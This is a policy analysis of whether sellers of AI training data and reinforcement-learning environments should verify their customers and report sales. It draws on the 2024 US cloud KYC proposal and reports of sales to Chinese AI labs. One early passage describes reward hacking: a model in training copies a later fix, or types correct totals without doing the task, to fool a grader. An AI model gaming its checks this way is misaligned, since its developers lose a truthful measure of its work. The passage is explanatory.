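# Know-your-customer and end-use reporting duties for AI training-data vendors

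## What data vendors sell, who buys it, and what "know your customer" means

Know-your-customer duties would require companies that sell training data to AI developers to establish who their customers are, ask what each purchase is for, and report some sales to a government. Banks have had similar duties for decades, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed them for companies that rent out computing power. No government appears to have imposed them on data vendors.

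A data vendor sells AI developers training material made or collected for them. The best known include the American companies Surge AI, Mercor and Turing. For years the typical product was labelled data, such as captioned pictures or chatbot replies rated by workers. Vendors now also sell simulated workplaces and problems written by professionals, which models use to practise doing a job from start to finish. A developer that buys these in bulk is probably building a system meant to work by itself, and its suppliers may learn this well before the public does.

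### From a copied spreadsheet to a changed model

A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting in which a model acts and receives a score. The model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, and they give a copy of Excel as one example of an environment.

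The vendor's engineers write a program that behaves like the spreadsheet, with cells, menus and working formulas. They often package it as a container, a self-contained bundle of software, so the developer can run as many copies as it likes on its own machines. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader. The prompt might be an instruction to build a pivot table (a summary grid) of revenue by region from a sheet of raw sales. The model opens the sheet, clicks, types and perhaps runs code. When it stops, the grader, here a small program, compares the table with a reference solution and returns a score, such as 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

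The model learns little from a single attempt, so the developer runs each task many times. Suppose the model, whose output varies by chance, succeeds in three of 64 attempts. Its average score is 3/64, or about 0.05. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt with that average, so each success is about 0.95 above it and each failure about 0.05 below. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the action sequences behind the three successes more likely and the other 61 slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore pay for tasks of a particular difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once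 the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

One copy of Excel can support hundreds of such tasks. Programming environments more often hold a single task each, because setting up a software project in a given state costs little. People in the trade disagree on where the environment ends and the task begins, and vendors usually sell the two together.

The grader is the part most likely to go wrong. A model in training can find ways to score highly without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In a programming task, the model may look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. In the spreadsheet example, it might type the right totals into plain cells without building a pivot table, and a poorly designed grader would give it full marks. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that robustness against reward hacking mattered more than any other quality and took many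 rounds of testing to achieve.

Most office work, unlike a pivot table, has no single right answer. For this work, vendors need expert tasks, which are problems written by skilled people, each with a grader or scoring guide used to decide whether a model solved it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. The vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint, then hires management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good deck. A second AI model can then grade thousands of attempts against the rubric.

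The experts who produce the data may not know who the customer is. Katya, a former content marketer identified by a pseudonym in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not say what the project was for.

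Evidence of how much such tasks improve a model comes mostly from vendors' own claims. Mercor published one such claim in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the share of problems the model solved on the first try in a separate set of 480 rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Vendors have a strong incentive to publish their best results. Still, fewer than two thousand tasks is a small shipment, and a regulator looking only for very large data transfers would miss it.

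### Why developers wanted environments, and who makes them

Developers trained the first chatbots on workers' examples of how a helpful assistant would reply and on workers' ratings of the models' own replies. According to 凤凰网, the resulting systems sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful, and the industry began to worry about a plateau. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model could improve by trial and error without a human judge. No comparable test existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create such tests, developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work looks like.

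A model's initial training can draw on text from the whole internet, but nobody had a comparable stock of scored tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says people must construct most of this material from scratch. It also gives the clearest evidence that the work was worthwhile. It reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from later training and the computing power used for it. The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, and the growth since then has been in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides.

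Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups serving this demand by January 2026. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some hire programmers abroad to build imitations of shopping and delivery websites. Others concentrate on software engineering, as Mechanize does, or build working copies of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail that a developer can combine into something like an office worker's computer setup.

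The large labelling firms sell environments too. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing can quickly recruit hundreds of doctors, lawyers or accountants, and a start-up founder told Barber and Denain that customers mostly pay for this: "they have the guys". These firms and the start-ups are already becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder that Mercor's own chief executive had backed, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. More financial detail has come out about Mercor than about any of the others. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build general-purpose AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of a financial document that The Information had obtained.

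Software companies are another source of environments, since they know their own products best. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, works with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe work with OpenAI. The terms are private, and Barber and Denain only infer that these partners help to build environments. AI developers also make environments and tasks themselves, and by several accounts are making more of them. China has its own vendors, which are about half a year behind Silicon Valley according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The best funded may be UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 for about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent.

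A vendor may or may not resell what it makes for one customer. An exclusive contract costs several times as much as a shared one. An off-the-shelf dataset, which is ready-made for sale to several customers, costs almost nothing to sell again. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts the gross margin on ready-made data at the vendor Micro1 at 80 to 90 percent. Mercor, which passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, had a gross margin of 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Vendors therefore have a clear incentive to resell, and it grows with time because an environment loses its value as models outgrow it.

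### How a bank knows its customer

Know your customer (KYC) is a seller's duty to establish who its customer is and judge the risk of serving them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the closely related practice of customer due diligence as gathering information about who uses a financial service, and why, to reduce financial crime.

Suppose a company that says it imports bicycle parts wants a bank account. The bank checks the company's registered name, address and official number against documents or databases. It also asks who ultimately owns or controls the company, because a shell company's name gives almost no information about the people behind it. The bank then assesses the risk and builds a profile of the customer's normal activity, based on its line of business, the countries involved and the payments it expects to make. A high-risk customer has to answer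 more questions or is refused the account. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for unusual activity. If the importer begins to receive large sums from strangers and send them abroad within the hour, and the bank finds no innocent explanation, it files a suspicious activity report with the authorities without telling the customer.

Banks need the profile because few payments are suspicious in themselves. A transfer that is suspicious for one customer might be ordinary for a currency dealer. A bank that knew only its customer's name could not tell these cases apart, and would have to report everything or nothing.

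Several people have suggested applying the practice to AI. BlueDot Impact describes two versions. In one, AI companies would check the users of models with dangerous abilities in areas such as biology or hacking. In the other, cloud providers would keep records on the developers who rent their machines, draw up a risk profile for each, and tell the US government when something looked wrong, such as a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. A data vendor could similarly ask for an explanation if a customer that claims to be making a customer-service chatbot orders several hundred copies of banking, email and programming software.

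Bank-style know-your-customer rules fit data vendors unevenly. Identity looks like the easy part, since a start-up with two customers and a contract worth six or seven figures a quarter presumably knows whom it invoices, though it is harder if the invoice names a subsidiary or an agent. The customer's purpose is less clear. When Barber and Denain asked a founder whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or only to produce model solutions for another kind of training, the founder thought the question "pretty hard to answer". Ongoing monitoring fits worst, because a vendor hands over a container and may never learn what ran inside it, whereas a bank sees each payment it processes. Vendors would therefore have to collect most of the required information at the time of sale or from repeat orders.

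### Tools, agents, and what an order might reveal

A tool does a bounded job on request, while an autonomous agent pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. A spreadsheet assistant that supplies a formula when asked and then waits is a tool. An agent told to close the month's accounts would search the mail for invoices, fill in the sheet, message a colleague about a missing figure and submit the result, choosing each step based on what the previous one turned up. There is no sharp line between the two, and one model can serve as either, depending on the software around it and how long its user lets it work unsupervised.

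The training data for tools and agents differs more than the finished products do. A developer can improve a tool with questions, good answers and a rubric. Training an agent requires an environment where its actions have consequences and an early mistake can spoil later steps. Kourabi and Patel describe newer environments that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor, in which a message arrives halfway through the task to ask for a change. A founder told Barber and Denain that the market is heading toward long tasks across several programs.

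So an order for such environments is evidence about what the buyer is making. For example, according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf.

Developers have dropped or suspended data vendors to keep their orders private. Scale AI was once among the largest vendors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it, several rival developers largely stopped buying, so that Meta would not see which data they most wanted. In the spring of 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, another vendor. Meta suspended its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how developers build their models (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). These reactions are the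 best evidence that vendors' order books contain valuable information, and they also show why developers would resist a duty to disclose them.

An order for environments doesn't prove that the buyer is building agents. Some customers buy environments only to test a model, although an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for testing. A copy of Excel can be used to train either a formula assistant or an automated accountant, at least if the tasks that come with it are short. Developers can also assemble agent tasks without a vendor. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took 24,667 programming tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Large purchases of long, many-program tasks are a good sign that the buyer is building agents, but a developer that makes no such purchases may be building them too.

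### The reports on Chinese buyers

Few people outside the industry paid attention to who bought from data vendors until 2026, when news came out that several of the buyers were Chinese.

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they believed Surge was selling to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and that access to these environments had played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They published no documents to support either claim.

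Forbes followed with an article by Anna Tong, which Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, dates to 5 August. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary from the magazine's Bosnian edition, says that documents obtained by Forbes show Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing working with large Chinese groups, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Some of the business was in off-the-shelf datasets. The article also reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, a figure widely repeated since.

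That number is weakly sourced. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, and they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance who were estimating the size of the market. It also covers every kind of data-labelling service. EconoTimes points out that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments, which is the figure a regulator of agent training would want.

ChinaTalk published its own investigation on 11 November and named Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varies by company, and the list does not establish that all nine sold environments. The evidence is strongest for Mercor. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer said that the developer also bought from Mercor. For Surge, ChinaTalk relied on SemiAnalysis,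 Forbes, the same anonymous source, and some signs it found itself that Tencent was a customer.

Vendors differ widely in how much of their revenue comes from China. The share was about 2 percent for Mercor in the second quarter, according to Forbes, while AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue there. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, so 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue is less than $12.3 million, or under $50 million a year at the same rate. With AfterQuery's $50 million or so, that leaves at least $400 million of the estimated $500 million to come from other vendors. Surge could account for much of it, since Kourabi and Patel put its annual revenue at close to $1 billion, but nobody has published its Chinese share. The estimate could also be too high.

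The Chinese developer Tencent had drawn up a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to Roko's Basilisk. A vendor that received such a request would learn something about its customer's ambitions that a bank statement would not show, though the request alone does not show that anyone filled it. ChinaTalk raises the concern that environments for programming or biology could help a model write cyberattacks or design weapons. However, its investigation did not establish that the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology, and it cautions that coding work alone does not necessarily make a model capable of hacking.

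ChinaTalk makes a less dramatic but more persuasive point that Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products Anthropic and OpenAI have already bought, and so avoid spending scarce computing power on bad environments. Even where an exclusive contract prevents resale, the vendor's staff remember what went wrong the first time. Palazzolo observes in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that these start-ups lack lasting protection against competitors. Such firms are unlikely to turn away a paying customer.

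Some vendors turn away Chinese model developers, or say they do. Ali Ansari, the founder of Micro1, has said publicly that his company does not sell to them, and by early December he and the head of Mercor were quarrelling in public over it. RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Mercor's chief confirmed the company has Chinese clients and put them at less than 1 percent of revenue. The earlier figure of 2 percent was for a single quarter, so the two figures could both be true, but outsiders cannot check either. Mercor does not seem to be retreating. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of a plan to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients.

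### What vendors must tell a government today

Know-your-customer rules appear to require very little of companies that sell AI training data. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the trade in training data has met no serious regulatory obstacle, according to Forbes BiH. BlueDot Impact notes that no customer due diligence scheme exists for AI. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal concerns rented computing, so it would not apply to a company that sells only data.

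Data vendors must obey the sanctions and export-control laws that bind every American company. These laws can forbid sales to particular buyers, so a prudent vendor checks its customers' names against the government's lists. This check is much narrower than KYC because it does not require the vendor to ask what the customer is building, draw up a profile, or routinely report who bought what. How far export controls apply to a spreadsheet copy or a set of graded problems is a separate legal question.

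Private contracts, if anything, encourage secrecy. Some vendors that Forbes approached would not discuss their business relationships, and others said they do not disclose their clients. Almost everything public about Chinese purchases came from leaked or privately shared documents, anonymous sources and rival founders with a grievance. An American official who wanted to know which developers bought agent environments last quarter would have to rely on publicly available newsletters or ask the vendors, who might not answer.

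## The proposed customer-identification rule for cloud computing

The closest model for a duty on data vendors is the customer-identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for companies that rent out computing power. Two researchers had set out the idea the year before. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule.

### The 2023 paper

Training a large AI model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and most developers rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in 2023 Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers check their largest customers, much as banks do.

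Egan and Heim argued against simply banning Chinese customers, who would go elsewhere or build their own capacity, at a cost to American cloud companies. They favored checks because cloud providers keep control of the chips they rent out. An exporter cannot recall a chip or see what it is doing once it has gone abroad, while a cloud provider measures how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. Egan and Heim also hoped the records would show the government who was building the most powerful models, at home and abroad, and help it check whether developers were keeping their voluntary safety commitments.

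Most cloud customers run ordinary software such as websites, so the duty would begin only above a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted to count the total number of computing operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Providers can work this out from the chip-hours they bill. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach the threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which would come after about 58 and 93 days in this example. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

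Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met it in 2023. They expected few borderline cases, because the leading developers use vastly more compute than anyone else. The government would have to revise the threshold regularly, since better training methods achieve the same results with less compute. They accepted that some smaller models would fall below the threshold, including specialised ones that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

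Above the threshold, the provider would record the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registries, and ask for a general account of the project. It would then compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government and report any match. The profile might include appearing on a US sanctions list or the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods), strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Apart from the size of the request, these factors mainly concern who the customer is rather than what it is building.

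The customer's account of its project is hard to verify. Some cloud services prevent even the provider from seeing the customer's data, and running a finished model for many users can take as much compute as training one. Egan and Heim thought providers could get some idea of the project from the order, particularly the type of chips and how the customer wants them connected. They left better methods to later research.

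They also drew a warning from banking. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers.

### What the Commerce Department proposed

The department started from a different problem, which was that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the department to propose rules under which cloud providers would verify their foreign customers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered it to add a report on foreigners who train powerful AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, combined the two in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National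 Emergency* (2024). The proposal would require an identity check for nearly every foreign cloud customer and a separate report on the few who train large models. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the wording of the rule in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The duties would apply to any American company that rents out processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. They would cover free trials and American companies that resell someone else's capacity, but not foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A data vendor might come close to meeting the definition if it hosted a programming environment on its own servers and let the customer's model run any code there.

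Each provider would need a written customer identification program for collecting and verifying its customers' identities. If a software company in Vietnam wanted an account, for example, the provider would collect its business names, main address, country of incorporation, email address, telephone number and payment details, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would log the IP address and time of each access. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, whom BIS defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25 percent of it.

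The provider would verify these details before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. The program would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. It also offered providers with good anti-abuse programs an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the report on AI training.

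The required details do not include what the customer wants the servers for, a question Egan and Heim would have included. A duty meant to find a particular kind of AI project would have to add that question.

Foreign resellers buy American cloud capacity and sell it on, sometimes without recording who their customers are. The American provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers ran a program that met the same standards, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS would thus police foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A regulator could apply the same method to agents who buy training data for others.

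Every year the provider would certify that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also report its number of customers, its foreign resellers, the tools it used to detect large training runs, and the number of foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, with the date it would close each one. The department could inspect the program and request an audit.

After consulting other departments, the Commerce Secretary could also impose "special measures". These could ban or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person who repeatedly used American servers for hacking, or for people in a country where many others did so. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. BIS was inconsistent about the starting date, giving 30 days after publication in its introduction to the proposal but allowing providers at least 180 days in the rule itself.

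### The report on large training runs

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer when a company deliberately avoids the facts. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer and would have to report once it finds out during training that the model will be more powerful than planned.

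BIS did not say how large a model had to be to meet the definition. It planned to publish technical conditions later, which might include the amount of compute used in pre-training (a model's initial training on broad data). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models.

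A threshold based only on pre-training would also miss many agents, because a developer can use its compute to teach an existing model to act. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI built several generations of products on the same base model, which a pre-training threshold would have counted once. BIS defined training more broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and this includes reinforcement learning.

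The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider's learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider by the same deadline, and the provider would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Besides the customer's details, the report would give:

- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates;
- information on training practices, including the main type of chip;
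- the customer's protections for the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

After receiving the initial report, BIS could ask for more information. The report would show that a foreign company was training a large model, but not whether it was a chatbot or an autonomous agent, because the form does not cover the training data or the model's purpose. Providers that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violators could be fined up to $1 million, and individuals among them could be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

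### The objections

BIS collected 21 comments in 2021, before it drafted the rule. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Some thought skilled attackers would get past any identity check, and others thought foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. BIS responded by letting each provider design a program to suit its size and risks.

This did not satisfy the industry. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the rule had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm companies and internet users. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim but predicted that the measures would be ineffective, make American providers less competitive and create new privacy risks.

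The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, made more specific objections in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It argued that to find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to ask Americans for proof of their status too. It also argued that holding so much information for so long is bad privacy practice and may conflict with European data protection law. CDT further objected that the report on AI training would contain subscriber details, such as email addresses and card numbers, that the US Stored Communications Act bars providers from disclosing without a subpoena or other legal process.

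The evasion objection is strong for a hacker, who may need one small server for a day. It is weaker for a developer that needs thousands of chips for months and, as Egan and Heim note, normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales team. The cost and privacy objections also apply mainly to the identity check, because it would cover so many accounts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, which shows how expensive checking every customer can become. A duty limited to very large purchases would avoid much of this, though it would still face CDT's objection about disclosure.

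### Where the law stands in late 2026

In March 2025, AGORA listed the rule as proposed but not finalised. Two months earlier, President Trump had revoked the Biden order that originally mandated the rule's report on AI training.

BIS turned to export controls instead. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes May 2025 guidance in which the bureau warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for companies headquartered in China would be a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. But BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies had relied on this view for nearly twenty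 years.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to American goods, software and technology where their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and had not passed the Senate by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, 2026). It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

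On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

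The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch. At the speed assumed in the example above, that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below the scale at which Egan and Heim wanted checks to begin.

The November rule brings know-your-customer checks into American export law, at least for this trade. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the centre will not provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a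 prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed a new statute to regulate remote access services. The rule works through chip exports and foreign data centres, so it does not replace the 2024 proposal, under which American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers. None of the law firms' accounts suggests that the rule applies to training data.

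### What carries over from computing to data

A cloud provider meters its customers' use by the hour, while a data vendor can usually count only what it delivers. Suppose a developer buys 2,000 tasks and runs each one 64 times, for 128,000 attempts. If it does this ten times, it makes 1.28 million attempts, and the vendor's invoice is the same. Mercor's claimed gains from a small set of tasks suggest that the number of tasks is also a poor guide to how much a model improves. Egan and Heim could defend a compute threshold by arguing that more compute typically produces a more capable model, but nobody has established a similar relationship for tasks. A vendor that hosted its environments could log every attempt, but developers used to running them in private would probably resist.

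Data is also easy to copy. A customer can keep a dataset indefinitely and duplicate it at almost no cost, whereas an hour of computing can be used only once. Egan and Heim favoured checks on cloud customers because a provider can cut them off. A data vendor loses that power on delivery and is in an even weaker position than a chip exporter, whose customers cannot copy the chips. A report made fifteen days into a training run that lasts months still gives officials time to intervene, but one made fifteen days after a dataset is delivered gives them only a record of the sale. A government that wanted to stop sales of data would need notice in advance.

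Repeat orders partly make up for this. A developer has to keep paying for compute as long as it trains, whereas it could in principle buy a dataset once. In practice, models outgrow their tasks and the developer has to order harder ones. Each order gives the vendor another chance to ask questions and notice a change in what the customer wants. The developer can avoid the questions by switching vendors. It can also make the next batch itself, which would be much easier than making its own chips.

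Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already have compliance staff. The data trade has dozens of small sellers, and starting one takes much less money than starting a cloud company. Supervising them would be harder, although most have few customers to check. Under the 2024 proposal, a small cloud reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program by agreement. A regulator could similarly write a standard program for small data vendors.

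Data vendors know more than cloud providers about a customer's purpose. A cloud provider sees how many chips a customer rents and how they are connected, but usually not what runs on them. A data vendor made the tasks, so it has some idea of the abilities the customer wants, even if it never learns how large the model is or how the developer will train it. A government that received reports from both could learn more about a project than it could from either alone.

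Copying the 2024 proposal unchanged would still miss many of the most important customers. The rule would stop applying to an account once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. That makes sense for a measure against foreign hackers, but a company secretly building an autonomous agent could just as well be in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest buyers of environments. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered any customer above the threshold, wherever it was based.

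A duty meant to find hidden agent projects would also need to cover American customers. Vendors would then not have to determine which customers are foreign, but the government would be collecting information about the confidential plans of its own companies. The duty would probably need a different legal basis, since the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal addresses foreign threats.

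## Deciding what the duty is for and which sales it covers

Whether the duty should cover American customers depends on what the government wants it to do. Suppose data vendors receive three orders. A small Californian company that has told nobody it is building agents orders 300 long tasks across email, chat and accounting software. Tencent orders a ready-made set of legal questions with graded answers. A university spin-off orders 50 virology problems. An official looking for undeclared agent projects would want to know about the Californian company's order, one trying to keep American expertise from China would want to know about Tencent's, and one worried about biological weapons would want to know about the spin-off's.

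Existing proposals each lean towards one of these aims. A drafter has to choose an aim early, because it determines which customers, products and sizes of sale the duty needs to cover.

### Finding undeclared agent projects

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) comes closest to a worked-out KYC duty for data vendors. The paper observes that developers can buy immense datasets in private deals that no outsider can trace, so somebody could build a dangerous model in secret. Under its proposal, vendors would verify customers' identities through independent sources and keep secure records of customers and transactions. Regulators would set the transaction size at which the duty begins, and could also single out certain types of data. Governments would write a standard procedure for the whole industry to keep costs down.

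Hausenloy and colleagues give no figures for the thresholds. They also leave it unclear how much the government would learn. In their summary, vendors would tell the government who has requested certain datasets, but in their fuller description, vendors would only keep records.

The proposal would introduce customer checks in the second of three phases. In the first, authors would hide canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters, in sensitive documents so that anyone can tell when a developer has collected the documents. In the second, vendors would start checking customers, and developers would start reporting their training datasets to a government auditor. If that proved insufficient, the government would require developers to filter out harmful material and protect their datasets from theft.

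If the aim is to find hidden projects, it makes sense to introduce the vendors' checks and the developers' reports together. An auditor could then compare the two sets of records and look for buyers who had declared nothing. The vendors' records alone would give the auditor a list of buyers but no way to tell which were hiding something.

A duty with this aim must also cover American customers, which would bring in much more of the trade. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) cites an estimate that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on specially prepared data, twice what the six largest Chinese developers together reportedly spend with American vendors. The subject of the tasks would hardly matter, since an agent can learn to work independently by filing expense reports. The duty could leave out most ordinary labelled data and concentrate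 on environments and long tasks.

The threshold should depend on the smallest project worth finding. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a report that Barber and Denain cite, but a threshold near that figure would reveal only companies that everyone knows about. A hidden project might spend a few million dollars on them. Mechanize, an environment vendor, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. At that rate, training on 5,000 tasks would take $12 million of computing, well below the scale at which Egan and Heim proposed to start checking cloud customers. Vendors' reports could therefore reveal agent projects too small for a cloud scheme to detect. However, Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, because expensive computing makes high-quality tasks seem cheap by comparison.

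Hausenloy and colleagues, who mainly had pre-training data in mind, argue that a model's need for data grows roughly in line with its computing power, so controlling large datasets gives some control over the growth of models. This argument is weaker for expert tasks, where a few thousand examples may be enough to matter. They also concede that developers may learn to generate data themselves, or to need less of it, and so avoid vendors altogether. A developer with something to hide has a particular reason to avoid vendors. One reason Barber and Denain heard for making environments in-house was to keep training priorities confidential.

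### Keeping expert data from rival states

Most politicians interested in data vendors are worried about China. Part of their case is that Chinese developers save computing power by buying what American developers have already tried. Surge's website advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". ChinaTalk cites a study in which models' attempts at tasks took up more than 70 percent of reinforcement learning time, and Chinese chips are short of the fast memory that those attempts need.

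A duty meant to keep American expertise from reaching China could exempt most American customers, except those buying for someone else, but it would have to cover nearly every product. For example, selling a set of graded legal answers to a Chinese buyer would transfer American lawyers' expertise even if no one trained an agent on it. The duty would also have to cover small sales, because the buyer needs only one copy.

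Reports alone would not keep data from anyone. The government would need the power to stop a sale before delivery, so the vendor would have to give notice or request permission in advance.

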